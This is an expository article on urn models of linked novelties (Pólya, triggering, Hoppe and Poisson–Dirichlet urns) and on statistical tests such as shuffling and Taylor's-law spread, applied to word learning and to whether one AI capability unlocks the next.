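# Does One AI Capability Unlock the Next? Urn Models of Linked Novelties and the Record of AI Progress

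## What is the adjacent possible, and what does it have to do with AI progress?

The adjacent possible is the set of everything that lies one step away from what already exists. Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist then at the Santa Fe Institute, developed the idea in the 1990s to describe how molecules and living things diversify. Other writers have since applied it to words, songs, inventions and software. The set changes because each new thing that comes into existence puts further possibilities within reach. AI models keep gaining abilities that earlier models lacked, and each new ability may bring others closer in the same way.

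### Kauffman's idea

Kauffman (2003) explained the term through chemistry in *Molecular autonomous agents*. He asked readers to imagine a box that holds 1,000 kinds of organic molecule, which he called the "actual". The molecules can react with one another, and some of the products will be kinds that the box did not hold before. The adjacent possible consists of every new kind that a single reaction can produce. A molecule that takes two reactions to make is outside it until the first reaction has happened. By Kauffman's account, the early Earth had a few hundred kinds of organic molecule and the living world now has trillions, so life has been moving into its adjacent possible for as long as it has existed.

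Life has produced very few of the possible proteins. There are about 10²⁶⁰ possible proteins that are 200 amino acids long (a 1 followed by 260 zeros). Kauffman calculated that making them all would take at least 10⁶⁷ times the current age of the universe, even if the known universe did nothing but build proteins of this length. Life has therefore followed one of a vast number of possible paths, and what it can reach next depends on the steps it has already taken.

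The idea took some years to reach print. Kauffman began a notebook called "Investigations" in December 1994, released a version of it as a preprint in September 1996 and turned it into a book in October 2000, as he recounts in the book's first chapter, *Prolegomenon to a General Biology* (2001). He also made two bolder claims about the adjacent possible. He proposed, as a candidate law, that living worlds may expand into it about as fast as they can without destroying the order they have already built. In a talk, *The Adjacent Possible* (2003), he added that this expansion increases "the diversity of what can happen next". He offered this as a guess and admitted that he had stated it poorly.

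Kauffman also claimed that nobody can list the possibilities in advance. His example in the talk was a squirrel whose ugly flaps of skin between its wrists and ankles turned out to work as wings when it jumped from a tree to escape an owl. Someone might have foreseen that use, but Kauffman doubted that anyone could list every use that every part of every organism might one day have. He did not know whether the obstacle was mathematical or practical. If he was right, the idea is awkward to test, because probability calculations usually start from a list of possible outcomes. In *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013) complained that it had been unclear how to get testable predictions from Kauffman's vision. They proposed a mathematical version in which an urn gains balls of new colours whenever somebody draws a colour for the first time.

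The phrase is best known from Johnson's (2010) popular book *Where Good Ideas Come From*, which compares the adjacent possible to a house that grows as a visitor walks through it. The visitor starts in a room with four doors. Opening one leads to a room with three more doors, none of which the visitor could have reached from the start. Johnson stressed what remains out of reach as much as what becomes possible, and the work of the British inventor Charles Babbage illustrates both. Babbage designed two calculating machines and finished neither. Others could build the simpler one, the Difference Engine, with the technology of the day, and a working version was on show in Paris by 1855. The Analytical Engine, a programmable computer that Babbage had largely sketched out by 1837, had no true successor for more than a century, because gears and switches were too slow and too many were needed.

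### Online video and a child's first words

YouTube is a more recent example of an idea that depended on earlier technologies. Three former PayPal employees started the site in 2005, and within sixteen months it was showing more than 30 million videos a day. Johnson argues that the same site would have flopped in 1995. Most people then connected to the web over telephone lines, and a two-minute clip could have taken an hour to download over a 14.4-kilobit-per-second modem. The founders also relied on Flash, a browser program for playing media, which first appeared in late 1996 and could not handle video until 2002.

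The two missing pieces differ in kind. Flash video was a component of the site. Fast connections helped video sharing, but also internet telephony, large downloads and much else, none of which had to unlock any of the others. Someone who saw only the launch dates of these services would find them bunched together and might wrongly conclude that one had led to the next.

Learning to talk is an everyday example, because the first words a child knows influence which words can come next. According to *A Theory of Language Learning* (2021), a child can learn a noun without knowing any other words, by working out from the situation what the speaker is referring to. Verbs are harder, but a child who knows the words for the people and things in a sentence has a better chance of guessing which action the verb describes. The theory therefore predicts that verb learning speeds up after roughly the first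 50 nouns, though this is an expectation rather than a measurement.

A related effect has been measured in how children learn words, and it is very small. *The Development of Early Phonological Networks* (Kalinowski, Hansel and colleagues, 2025) followed the vocabularies of 326 Norwegian children through repeated questionnaires to their parents. The children tended to learn words that sounded like words they already said, and this similarity predicted the next word better than similarity to the words that researchers assumed to be around them. But adding both kinds of similarity to a statistical model raised the share of variation it explained only from 44.2 to 44.8 per cent, and their influence faded as the children grew. Age, word length and how common a word is accounted for most of the variation that the model explained.

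Words can also depend on other words in more than one way. *Using Known Words to Learn More Words* (2020) describes three hypotheses that the psychologist Thomas Hills and colleagues had tested. A child might next learn a word that goes with the best-connected words in the child's vocabulary, the word that goes with the most known words, or the best-connected word the child hasn't yet learned. Under the third hypothesis, the surrounding speech produces a pattern in the order of learning, and known words need not help the child learn new ones.

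*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) reports a much stronger regularity. Among 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, children needed fewer and fewer exposures to learn a word as they got older. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank considers two main explanations. Children's memory and processing speed improve with age, which would make all words easier at once. Children also use the language they know to work out new words, which is an example of the adjacent possible. Either could make learning speed up, but Frank fitted models to observed growth rather than running an experiment, so the evidence does not show which explanation is right. The same difficulty arises in studying AI progress.

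### The vocabulary of AI progress

In AI, a model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers run a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the model does better on a large body of data, rather than writing the behaviour by hand. A language model is first trained mainly to predict the next piece of a text. A training run is one such process from beginning to end. Developers save copies of the model during the run, called checkpoints. By testing the checkpoints in sequence, researchers can see when a skill appeared, much as repeated questionnaires show when a child began to use a word.

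Scale means how many parameters a model has, how much data it learns from and how much calculation its training takes. That calculation is called compute. Researchers measure it in arithmetic operations, but people also use the word loosely for the chips that perform them. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) and about a hundred other experts reviewed the evidence on AI in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. According to the blog post *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* on Inside Privacy, recent advances came from more compute, better algorithms, and larger and better datasets.

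A capability is something a model can do, such as translating a sentence or repairing a faulty program. Researchers measure capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. To date a capability's arrival, they have to choose a pass mark and note the first model, checkpoint or day at which a score exceeds it, called a threshold crossing. A different pass mark can change the date, and sometimes the order in which capabilities arrive. The choice also matters to the dispute over "emergent" abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and are often said to appear abruptly.

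When two quantities follow a power law, multiplying one by a given factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor, whatever the starting point. Johnson's example is a rule that the Swiss scientist Max Kleiber found for animals. A cow weighs about a thousand times as much as a woodchuck and lives about 5.5 times as long. By the same rule, an animal a thousand times heavier than the cow would live about 5.5 times as long as the cow. Lifespan grows far more slowly than weight, but in other power laws the second quantity grows faster than the first. Johnson reports that a city ten times larger than its neighbour was seventeen times more innovative. Any power law is a straight line on a graph whose axes both go up in multiples (1, 10, 100).

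### One question at three levels

Suppose a model gains ability A and later ability B. A may be a prerequisite for B in the broad sense that it made B more likely, either because B requires A or because A makes B much easier to learn. A and B may instead be independent jumps, in which case their order is an accident. Or they may have a common cause, such as more compute, and B came later only because it needed more of it.

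A comes before B in all three stories, so the order of events can't show which is right. The stories differ in what would have happened under other conditions. Suppose two models are alike except that the developers have kept one from learning A. If A opens the way to B, that model will gain B late or never. If the two abilities are independent, or if compute brings both, it will gain B on schedule. Changing the amount of compute can distinguish these last two cases, because extra compute brings A and B forward together if it is their common cause, but not if they are independent. Real cases can mix all three explanations, as online video did.

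In Kauffman's adjacent possible, the set of possibilities grows, which requires more than a link between A and B. A fixed ladder of skills also has links, but all its rungs are there from the start. Benchmarks are poorly suited to showing this growth because each is a list written beforehand and can measure only the abilities its makers thought to test. If nobody can list the possibilities in advance, benchmark scores will miss some of the expansion.

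*Dynamics on expanding spaces* (Loreto, Servedio and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a novelty, which may be new to only one person, from an innovation, which is new to everybody. A song can be a novelty to a listener decades after its release. This distinction gives three levels for AI.

The smallest is a single training run. The items are skills, and time is measured by the amount of training so far. It is easy to see how learning skill A could help with skill B, because the same network learns both and can reuse what it learned from A.

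At the next level researchers compare many models of growing size. Suppose a small model can do A, and a larger one can do A and B. If developers trained the two separately, the small model's learning A cannot have caused the large one to learn B. Any unlocking must have happened during the large model's own training, which a comparison of finished models does not show. Kalinowski and colleagues make a similar objection to vocabulary studies that compare the typical words of younger and older children. To find out whether the words a child knows influence which words the child learns later, they argue, researchers have to follow the same child.

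The widest level covers the dates when anyone in the field first achieves something. At this level, one advance can lead to another through people and tools. For example, a laboratory publishes a method and others build on it, or a model that writes good code helps engineers build its successor. Funding, the supply of chips and attention to the field also grow over the same years, and any of these could be a common cause of several advances.

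The answer may differ by level. Skills could be independent within every training run while the field's first demonstrations of them depend heavily on one another, because researchers learn from each other's results. Conversely, every network might learn skills in the same strict order, each depending on the last, while a comparison across model sizes would seem to show only that compute improves everything. Evidence from one level therefore doesn't automatically apply to another.

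### Why the answer matters for safety

Developers and governments want to know about a dangerous AI capability before it arrives, but at present they often can't. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes Bengio and colleagues as writing that how and why models acquire new capabilities is "often difficult to predict, even for developers". Safeguards take time to build, and AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that Bengio, who chaired the safety report, called the gap between the pace of the technology and the ability to protect against its risks a critical challenge.

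Suppose A is the ability to find security flaws in software, and B is the ability to carry out a whole cyberattack unaided. If the two arrive independently, seeing A does not help predict when B will come. An evaluator could estimate from past records how often new abilities appear, but would get little warning of any particular one.

If one AI capability opens the way to another, testing for the first gives a safety team time to prepare for the second. But the first may also open the way to several others. After a period with few new capabilities, a number of them could arrive close together, and a team that had prepared for only one would have to deal with them all.

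A common cause can also produce a cluster of capabilities. If that cause is compute, evaluators would do best to watch compute itself. Keeping capability A out of a model, for example by removing the relevant material from its training data, would delay capability B if B depends on A, but not if compute alone brings both.

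## How does an urn work in which each novelty adds further possibilities?

The urn that Tria and colleagues proposed in 2013 extends a much older one named after the mathematician George Pólya. In both, a ball stands for something that can happen, such as a writer using a word, and its colour identifies the word. The balls in the urn represent what could happen next, and the sequence of colours drawn so far is the history.

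### Pólya's urn

Pólya's original urn begins with one red ball and one black ball. A player draws a ball at random, notes its colour, and puts it back with one extra ball of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, and the chance of red has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. Drawing a colour makes that colour more likely on the next draw, which made the urn a natural model for the spread of infectious disease. According to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, Pólya had this use in mind, among others.

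As the draws go on, the share of red balls settles at a random value, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Early draws have the most influence because the urn still holds few balls. The first draw changes the share of red by 17 percentage points, and the thousandth changes it by at most a tenth of a point.

This urn only ever holds red and black balls, so it can describe how habits form but not how anything new appears.

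### New colours after a first-time draw

The urn with triggering starts with N₀ balls, each of a different colour. After every draw, the player puts the ball back with ρ (rho) extra copies. This step is called reinforcement, and it also occurs in Pólya's urn. If the colour has never been drawn before, the draw is a novelty, and the player also adds ν+1 balls (ν is nu), each of a different colour new to the urn. This step is called triggering, and it represents the growth of the adjacent possible.

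Each novelty uses up one undrawn colour and adds ν+1 new ones, so the stock of undrawn colours grows by ν. The "+1" simplifies the bookkeeping by replacing the colour just drawn. If ν is zero, the stock stays the same size.

Suppose the urn starts with the colours A, B and C, with ρ = 2 and ν = 1. Every draw then adds two copies of the drawn colour, and every novelty also adds two new colours. The player draws A, then B, then A again.

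| Draw | Urn afterwards | Undrawn colours | Balls | Chance that the next draw is a novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | A, B, C | 3 | 3 | 3/3 (100%) |
| A (new) | 3 A, B, C, P, Q | 4 | 7 | 4/7 (57%) |
| B (new) | 3 A, 3 B, C, P, Q, R, S | 5 | 11 | 5/11 (45%) |
| A (repeat) | 5 A, 3 B, C, P, Q, R, S | 5 | 13 | 5/13 (38%) |

The chance of a novelty falls at every step, even after B, which added more undrawn colours than it used up. If the third draw had also been a novelty, the urn would have held six undrawn colours among 15 balls, so the chance of another novelty would have been 40%. That is higher than the 38% after the repeat, but still lower than the 45% before the third draw.

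### The growth equation and its three regimes

The same counting works for any number of draws. Let n be the number of draws so far and D the number of distinct colours among them. The urn started with N₀ undrawn colours and each novelty has added ν, so N₀ + νD remain. Each draw has added ρ copies and each novelty a further ν+1 balls, so the urn holds N₀ + (ν+1)D + ρn balls in all. The chance of a novelty is the first number divided by the second. Since D goes up by one whenever a novelty occurs, this chance is also the average increase in D per draw:

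dD/dn = (N₀ + νD) / (N₀ + (ν+1)D + ρn)

Writing it as a rate of change treats the draws as continuous, which is a good approximation after many draws. By then N₀ is also small compared with the other terms, and Tria, Loreto and Servedio (2018), in *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws are determined by the expansion into the adjacent possible*, drop it to solve the equation.

One possibility is that novelties make up a steady share c of all draws, so that D = cn. Substituting this into the equation gives c = νc / ((ν+1)c + ρ), and therefore c = (ν − ρ)/(ν + 1). The share must be positive, so this solution requires ν to be larger than ρ. Triggering then outweighs reinforcement, and D grows in proportion to the number of draws.

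If ν is smaller than ρ, D/n cannot settle at a steady share and shrinks towards zero. The term (ν+1)D then becomes negligible next to ρn, which leaves dD/dn ≈ (ν/ρ)(D/n). So 1% more draws bring roughly (ν/ρ)% more novelties, and D follows a power law, growing as n raised to the power ν/ρ. Linguists call this pattern Heaps' law, because the number of different words in a text grows with the text's length in much the same way. The power, usually written γ, is at most 1.

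On the borderline, where ν equals ρ, D grows as n divided by its logarithm. The share of novelties still falls, but extremely slowly.

For an urn with ρ = 4 and ν = 2, the power is 1/2, and the 2018 solution gives D ≈ 0.63√n. That is about 63 novelties after 10,000 draws and 126 after 40,000, so four times as many draws produce only twice as many novelties. If ν is raised to 6 and ρ stays at 4, D grows linearly and is about 2n/7. The urn then produces roughly 2,860 novelties after 10,000 draws and 11,430 after 40,000.

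The power 1/2 is more dependable than the multiplier 0.63. Santoro, Petri and Tria (2025), in *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties*, solved the equation without dropping N₀. Their long-run formula gives a multiplier of 0.63 for an urn that starts with one ball and about 1.10 for one that starts with three, but the power is the same in every case. The formula needs a further correction when the urn starts with only a ball or so. The power also doesn't require ρ and ν to be fixed. In simulations by Tria and colleagues, they varied at random from step to step around averages of 8 and 5, and D still grew with the power 5/8. A model that needed a fixed ν would be of little use, because real novelties surely differ in how much they open up.

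Reinforcement also makes some colours far more common than others. With the colours ranked from most to least frequent, the frequency of the rarer ones is inversely proportional to their rank raised to the power ρ/ν, a form of Zipf's law. If ρ = 4 and ν = 2, the 40th colour is drawn about a quarter as often as the 20th.

### Why novelties can grow rarer

Novelties don't come faster and faster in this urn, even though each one adds more possibilities than it uses up. When ν is below ρ, they become rarer per draw.

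An urn with ρ = 4, ν = 2 and one starting ball holds about 127 undrawn colours among some 40,190 balls after 10,000 draws, so about one draw in 316 is a novelty. The next novelty raises the number of undrawn colours to 129 and makes a further novelty about 1.6% more likely. But that further novelty takes about 310 draws, and the copies added in the meantime lower the chance of a novelty by about 3%. By draw 40,000 the number of undrawn colours has doubled while the urn has become four times as large, so only about one draw in 630 is a novelty.

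Triggering still has an effect in the slow regime. The chance of a novelty falls as a sequence gets longer, but at any given length it is higher where more colours have already appeared. After many draws, the chance is roughly ν/ρ times D/n, so a run of 10,000 draws that has produced 120 colours is twice as likely to produce a novelty next as one that has produced 60. *Alternative routes to universal diversity scaling in component systems* (Mazzolini, Agasso and colleagues, 2026) calls this effect "diversity-generates-diversity".

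Early luck therefore has lasting effects, as it does in Pólya's urn. *Taylor's law in innovation processes* (Tria, Crimaldi and colleagues, 2020) describes how separate runs of identical urns behave over a very long time. If ν is below ρ, the number of novelties in each run settles to its own multiple of n to the power ν/ρ, and the runs never converge. If ν is above ρ, all runs approach the same steady rate of novelties. Taylor's law, one of the tests for triggering, is based on this difference between runs.

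The pace of novelties also depends on how strongly people repeat what they already know. *Damping effect in innovation processes* (Aletti and Crimaldi, 2021) describes a variant in which the number of balls of a colour at first grows in proportion to the number of times it has been drawn. Past a threshold, it grows only with the square root of that number. Familiar colours then take up a smaller share of the urn, and D grows in proportion to the number of draws. The triggering rule is unchanged, so weaker repetition alone can keep novelties coming at a steady pace.

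With ν = 6 and ρ = 4, novelties settle at two in every seven draws, so they appear at a steady rate. A larger ν would raise that share, but no urn can produce more than one novelty per draw. Lasting acceleration therefore has to come from making more draws each year.

In the equation, n counts draws rather than days, so the number of novelties found each year depends partly on how quickly players draw. If they make 10,000 draws a year from the urn with ρ = 4 and ν = 2, the 0.63√n formula predicts 63 novelties in the first year, 26 in the second and 20 in the third. If they instead make 30,000 draws in the second year and 50,000 in the third, they will find 63 every year. The yearly number of novelties will rise only if the number of draws grows faster than that. If a draw stands for one experiment at an AI laboratory, the yearly number of new abilities could grow because laboratories are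 running many more experiments, even while each experiment becomes less likely to turn up anything new.

### An urn with themes

In the plain urn, a novelty adds new colours but doesn't make them especially likely to be drawn next. In this model, a listener who discovers a singer is no more likely to try that singer's other songs than any other unheard song in the urn. People tend to follow up what they have just found, so Tria and colleagues also built a version in which colours belong to themes.

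All the colours added to the urn after one novelty share a new theme. On the next draw, a ball has a weight of 1 if it shares a theme with the ball just drawn, if the ball just drawn triggered its arrival, or if its own colour triggered the arrival of the theme just drawn. Every other ball has a weight of η (eta), which is between 0 and 1. When η is 1, the model is the same as the plain urn.

Suppose the urn starts with A and B, which share a theme, and that ρ = 2, ν = 1 and η = 0.1. The player draws A, which brings in P and Q, and then P, which brings in R and S. The urn now holds ten balls: three each of A and P, and one each of B, Q, R and S. In the plain urn, B would have one chance in ten of being drawn next. With themes, the other nine balls are all related to P and keep their full weight, while B has a weight of only 0.1. Although B has been available from the beginning, its chance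 falls to one in 91 because the draws have moved to a different theme.

Themes make novelties of one kind come in bursts, and they can slow discovery as a whole. The 2013 calculation gives only a range for the power in Heaps' law, from ην/ρ to ν/ρ, with each limit capped at 1. One of the simulations used ρ = 8, ν = 10 and η = 0.3. In the plain urn with the same ρ and ν, D would grow in proportion to n because ν exceeds ρ. With themes, the lower limit on the power is 0.375, because the player keeps returning to familiar colours within a theme.

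In later simulations, *The dynamics of higher-order novelties* (2023) found that when ην/ρ was no more than about 0.3 or 0.4, some runs had a power close to ην/ρ and others a power close to 1, with almost none in between. At higher values, only the runs with a power close to 1 remained. A player who draws a new colour is likely to draw another, because the player tends to move on to related colours and nearly all of those are also new, while a player who is going round familiar colours tends to stay among them. At the lower values of ην/ρ, knowing the rules and all their settings would therefore not be enough to forecast whether discoveries will come slowly or quickly.

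### Urns without triggering

To see how much of this behaviour is due to triggering, we can compare it with an urn that starts with every colour it will ever hold. Tria and colleagues worked out this urn's growth in the 2018 paper. If it starts with 1,000 colours, D can never exceed 1,000. With ρ = 4, their formula gives about 81 novelties in the first 100 draws, 605 after 10,000 and 719 after 40,000. At first almost every draw is new, so a short record could look like the fast regime of the urn with triggering. Later, novelties become rare both because the undrawn colours are running out and because copies of the others pile up.

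The other comparison is an urn that never runs out of new colours, but in which one novelty does not make another more likely. Hoppe (1984) devised it in *Pólya-like urns and the Ewens' sampling formula* for a problem in genetics, where new variants of a gene arise by mutation. The urn starts with one black ball of mass θ (theta). All other balls have mass 1, and the chance of drawing a ball is proportional to its mass. After each draw, the player puts the ball back and adds another, which has a new colour if the drawn ball was black and the same colour as the drawn ball otherwise.

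After n draws the coloured balls have a total mass of n, so the chance of a new colour on the next draw is θ/(θ + n). This chance doesn't depend on how many colours have been found, so a player who has found 50 and one who has found five face the same chance after the same number of draws. As Loreto and colleagues put it, "one novelty does nothing to facilitate another". Of the urns described here, Hoppe's comes closest to the idea of independent jumps.

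The expected number of colours after n draws is the sum of the chances of a new colour at each draw, θ/θ + θ/(θ+1) + θ/(θ+2) and so on, which is approximately θ ln(1 + n/θ), where ln is the natural logarithm. Logarithmic growth is slower than any power law. With θ = 10, the formula gives about 69 colours after 10,000 draws, slightly more than the 63 from the urn with ρ = 4 and ν = 2. After 40,000 draws it gives only 83, compared with 126 from the other urn. An observer could not distinguish the two urns from a single count, but might be able to from two counts taken far enough apart.

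The urn with triggering behaves like Hoppe's urn when ν is zero. Each novelty then uses one undrawn colour and adds another, so the number of undrawn colours stays at N₀. Together, the undrawn colours do what the black ball does in Hoppe's urn.

### The Poisson–Dirichlet rule

Statisticians already had a formula in which novelties do help one another. In the Poisson–Dirichlet process, the chance that the next item is new is

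(θ + aD) / (θ + n)

where a is at least 0 and less than 1. Suppose a = 0.5 and θ = 1, and that 100 draws have produced 20 distinct items. The chance of a novelty is (1 + 10)/(1 + 100), or about 11%. If the same 100 draws had produced 40 distinct items, it would be 21%. If it had taken 200 draws to find the 20 items, it would be 5.5%. Setting a to zero removes D from the formula and leaves Hoppe's urn.

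The extra chance of a novelty comes from the familiar items. An item that has already come up k times comes up next with probability (k − a)/(θ + n). In the example, an item seen ten times has a chance of 9.5/101 rather than 10/101. The rule subtracts half a count from each of the 20 known items and adds those ten counts to the share for novelties. The more distinct items there are, the more probability moves to the next new one.

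A small change turns the urn with triggering into exactly this process. When a colour is drawn for the first time, the player adds ρ − (ν+1) extra copies of it instead of ρ, along with the usual ν+1 new colours. Every draw then adds ρ balls in total, whether or not it is a novelty. The parameters of the two models are related by a = ν/ρ and θ = N₀/ρ, so an urn with four starting balls, ρ = 4 and ν = 2 has a = 0.5 and θ = 1. After 100 draws and 20 novelties, it holds 44 undrawn colours among 404 balls, which is again about 11%. The number of extra copies can't be negative, so ρ must be at least ν+1, and the Poisson–Dirichlet process therefore covers only the regimes in which novelties grow rarer.

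The change also makes the sequence exchangeable, meaning its probability depends on how often each colour appears but not on the order. In the urn from the three-draw example, under the ordinary rules, the chance of drawing a colour, repeating it and then finding a new one is 3/7 × 4/9, or 19%. The chance of drawing a colour, finding a new one and then returning to the first is 4/7 × 3/11, or 16%. The second order is less likely because a novelty adds more balls than a repeat does, which makes a return to the first colour less likely. Under the modified rule, both orders have a chance of 4/35, or 11%.

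Exchangeability makes the mathematics much easier, but Tria and colleagues call it a strong and sometimes unrealistic assumption, because it leaves out cause and effect. In an exchangeable process, a history in which A came before B is as probable as the same history with A and B swapped, so we cannot tell from their order whether A made B possible.

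## How can linked novelties be told apart from independent jumps?

Many processes besides an urn with triggering can produce a steady supply of new things. To find out whether one novelty leads to another, researchers have to compare the urn with processes in which novelties arise independently, and find a measurement that differs between the two.

### The rival explanations

The simplest alternative to linked novelties is that novelties arrive at a constant rate. Each draw has the same chance of being new, say 1%, however many novelties have come before, so 10,000 draws produce about 100 novelties. In a variant, the chance falls over time on a schedule fixed in advance. In both versions, an early novelty doesn't make later ones more likely.

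Another rival explanation is a fixed list, in which every item exists from the start and each draw is independent of the others. A few items are common and most are rare, following Zipf's law. Rare items turn up late only because they are rare. In one theory of this form, language models acquire separate skills, called quanta, in order of how often each is useful.

A large fixed urn, such as the one with 1,000 colours, also contains all its colours from the start, but reinforcement makes its draws dependent.

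A common cause is harder to rule out than any of these. It can produce clusters of novelties and give some histories many more novelties than others, even when no novelty leads to another.

### Why the growth curve is not enough

Heaps' law alone can't confirm the urn model, because independent draws from a fixed list can produce it too. Suppose the frequency of each item on an endless list is proportional to 1 divided by the square of its rank, so the tenth item is a hundredth as common as the first. After n draws, the expected count of an item is about 0.61n divided by its rank squared, which falls to one at a rank of about 0.78√n. An observer has probably seen the items up to that rank and missed most of the rest, so the number of distinct items grows as the square root of n. Counting the rarer items that turn up by luck raises the total to about 1.38√n, or 138 items after 10,000 draws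 and 276 after 40,000.

The urn with ρ = 4 and ν = 2 also gives Heaps' law with a power of 1/2. Adding Zipf's law to the comparison doesn't help tell the two cases apart. Tria, Loreto and Servedio (2018) point out in *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws* that a list whose frequencies are proportional to rank to the power −α, with α above 1, gives Heaps' law with the power 1/α, and the urn links the two powers in the same way.

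The curve can still provide evidence against some rival explanations. If novelties arrive at a constant rate, the curve is a straight line, and if they are drawn from a fixed urn, it eventually levels off. But the levelling off may come too late for anyone to see. Allegri, Nauta and De Domenico (2026), in *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling*, describe three stages in sampling from a long finite list: the number of distinct items grows in proportion to the number of draws, then follows a power law, then reaches a plateau. Most of the data sets they examined, which ranged from texts to microbes, never reached the plateau.

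### Shuffling the record

The growth curve does not depend on what the novelties are. If one novelty leads to another, related novelties should appear close together in the record, and shuffling the record should break up these clusters.

Tria and colleagues applied this test in 2013 to four records of human activity. One held about 19 million plays by 1,000 users of the music site Last.fm, and the researchers treated songs by the same artist as related. Another held the edits to English Wikipedia up to March 2012, and they treated two pages as related if the same older page was the first to link to both. In both records, they kept only each user's first play of each song or first edit of each page, so that repeated plays or edits could not create a cluster.

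They measured the gaps between successive events in the same group, and also the group's entropy, which shows how evenly its events are spread. For a group with k events, they cut the record into k equal stretches, starting from the group's first event, and counted the events in each. If stretch i holds fᵢ events, the entropy is

−Σ (fᵢ/k) ln(fᵢ/k) / ln k

The entropy is 1 if every stretch holds one event and 0 if a single stretch holds them all. Four events that fall into the stretches as 2, 1, 1 and 0 have an entropy of 0.75.

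That number means little by itself, because four events scattered at random over a long record average about 0.66. Tria and colleagues therefore compared each record with two kinds of shuffled copy. A global shuffle put the whole record in random order. For each group, a local shuffle reordered only what came after the group's first event, so that the group could not look clustered merely because it started late.

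In both Last.fm and Wikipedia, the real record had lower entropy than the shuffled copies and many more short gaps between related events. The same pattern appeared for individual listeners and editors. The other two records were about 4,600 English texts from Project Gutenberg and some 140 million tags that users of the bookmarking site Delicious had attached to web pages. Both showed clustering, but neither came with ready-made groups. For the books, the researchers treated each word as its own group, so the result shows that writers return to words they have recently used. This is weaker evidence that one new word leads to another.

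These results count against independent draws with unchanging frequencies, but they don't rule out a temporary common cause. Tria and colleagues found that entropy dipped for some listeners at around ten songs per artist, and suggested that people were playing whole albums. Someone who puts on an album may hear ten unfamiliar songs in a row, although all ten were available from the beginning. In AI, the release of one large model could produce a similar cluster of firsts. The researchers called their measures indirect because they could see what people did but not the possibilities that each novelty opened up.

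A record without clusters wouldn't rule out triggering either. The plain urn model includes triggering, but its draws aren't weighted toward related colours, so Tria and colleagues needed the version with themes to reproduce the clustering.

Researchers can also look for order without sorting items into groups. *The dynamics of higher-order novelties* counts new ordered pairs of neighbouring items as well as new items. The sequence ABABABAB contains two distinct items and only two ordered pairs, AB and BA. AABBABBA has the same items in the same numbers but contains all four possible pairs, so counting pairs distinguishes the two sequences even though counting distinct items does not.

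### The spread between histories

Taylor's law provides a test that requires many histories but no groups. Researchers count the novelties in each history after the same number of draws. The standard deviation of these counts, here called the spread, measures how far a typical history lies from the average. Taylor's law describes how the spread grows as the average rises.

For independent draws from a fixed list, the spread in the number of novelties is at most the square root of the mean. An item with probability q of having turned up by a given draw adds q to the mean and q(1 − q) to the variance, which is the square of the spread. Because q(1 − q) is never larger than q, these contributions to the variance can't add up to more than the mean. A draw that yields one item also can't yield another, which only lowers the variance. Mazzolini and colleagues derive the same limit for any process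 in which the chance of a novelty doesn't depend on how many have already occurred, such as arrival at a constant rate or Hoppe's urn. A fixed urn also stays below this limit, because each novelty leaves fewer undrawn colours.

In the urn with ν below ρ, a history that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead, so the spread between histories grows in proportion to the mean. The Poisson–Dirichlet process behaves the same way, and its formula gives exact figures. The examples below use a = 0.5 and θ = 1.

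| Expected novelties | Largest spread if the draws are independent | Spread in the Poisson–Dirichlet process |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 42 |
| 400 | 20 | 168 |

When 100 novelties are expected, which takes about 2,040 draws, the Poisson–Dirichlet spread is more than four times the limit for independent draws. When only five are expected, the spread is still within that limit, so a short list of abilities could not distinguish linked novelties from independent jumps.

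The spread of 42 applies before anyone has seen the history. If the first 100 draws have produced 20 distinct items, the expected total after 2,040 draws is about 97, with a spread of only 18, because much of the uncertainty came from those early draws. A spread of 42 is therefore too wide for a forecaster who already knows how a history began.

Triggering can also occur without the large spread. In their later work on Taylor's law, Tria and colleagues estimated how the urn behaves when ν is above ρ. If ν is between ρ and 2ρ, the spread grows as the mean to the power ρ/ν. If ν is more than 2ρ, the exponent is 1/2, the same as for independent draws. Very strong triggering produces a steady stream of novelties, and differences between histories average out. These exponents rest partly on a mathematical conjecture, but simulations agreed with them.

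### When a common cause produces the same spread

The number of distinct words varies far more across real texts than independent draws allow. In *Scaling laws and fluctuations in the statistics of word frequencies* (2014), Gerlach and Altmann studied Wikipedia articles, papers in the journal PLOS ONE and a large collection of books. In all three, the spread in the number of distinct words was about a tenth of the mean. For texts expected to contain 10,000 distinct words, the spread would be about 1,000, while independent draws from one list would allow at most 100.

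Shuffling the words within each article did not visibly change the spread, so word order could not explain it. Gerlach and Altmann traced it to differences in topic. The word "network" accounts for about 29 words in every 100,000 in PLOS ONE, but its share varies more than tenfold from one article to another. When Gerlach and Altmann gave each text its own word frequencies, independent draws reproduced the spread in the PLOS ONE papers, although no word in this model leads to another.

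Suppose, for example, that half of all histories come from a rich list that yields 120 novelties on average and half from a poor list that yields 80, with independent draws in both. The overall average is 100. Luck within each list adds at most 100 to the variance, and the gap between the lists adds 20², or 400, so the spread (standard deviation) can reach about 22. If both lists yield four times as many novelties, luck adds at most 400 and the gap adds 80², or 6,400. The spread can then reach about 82 around an average of 400, so it grows nearly in proportion to the average.

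Hidden differences also produce the same pattern as the urn's main rule, that histories with more novelties so far are more likely to produce another. A history with 125 novelties probably comes from the rich list, so its next draw is more likely to be new. Mazzolini and colleagues show that the average growth, the spread and the apparent chance of a novelty, even taken together, can't distinguish the urn from the hidden lists. They found the same patterns in 7,137 Lego sets, although designers don't choose bricks by drawing them one after another from an urn, and some themes use a wider range of bricks than others.

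Sorting the sets by theme accounted for some of the variation, but the spread within a theme still grew in proportion to the mean. Mazzolini and colleagues could not tell whether finer, unrecorded differences caused this or whether variety itself produced more variety. Sorting AI models into a few broad groups may likewise fail to remove a common cause from the data.

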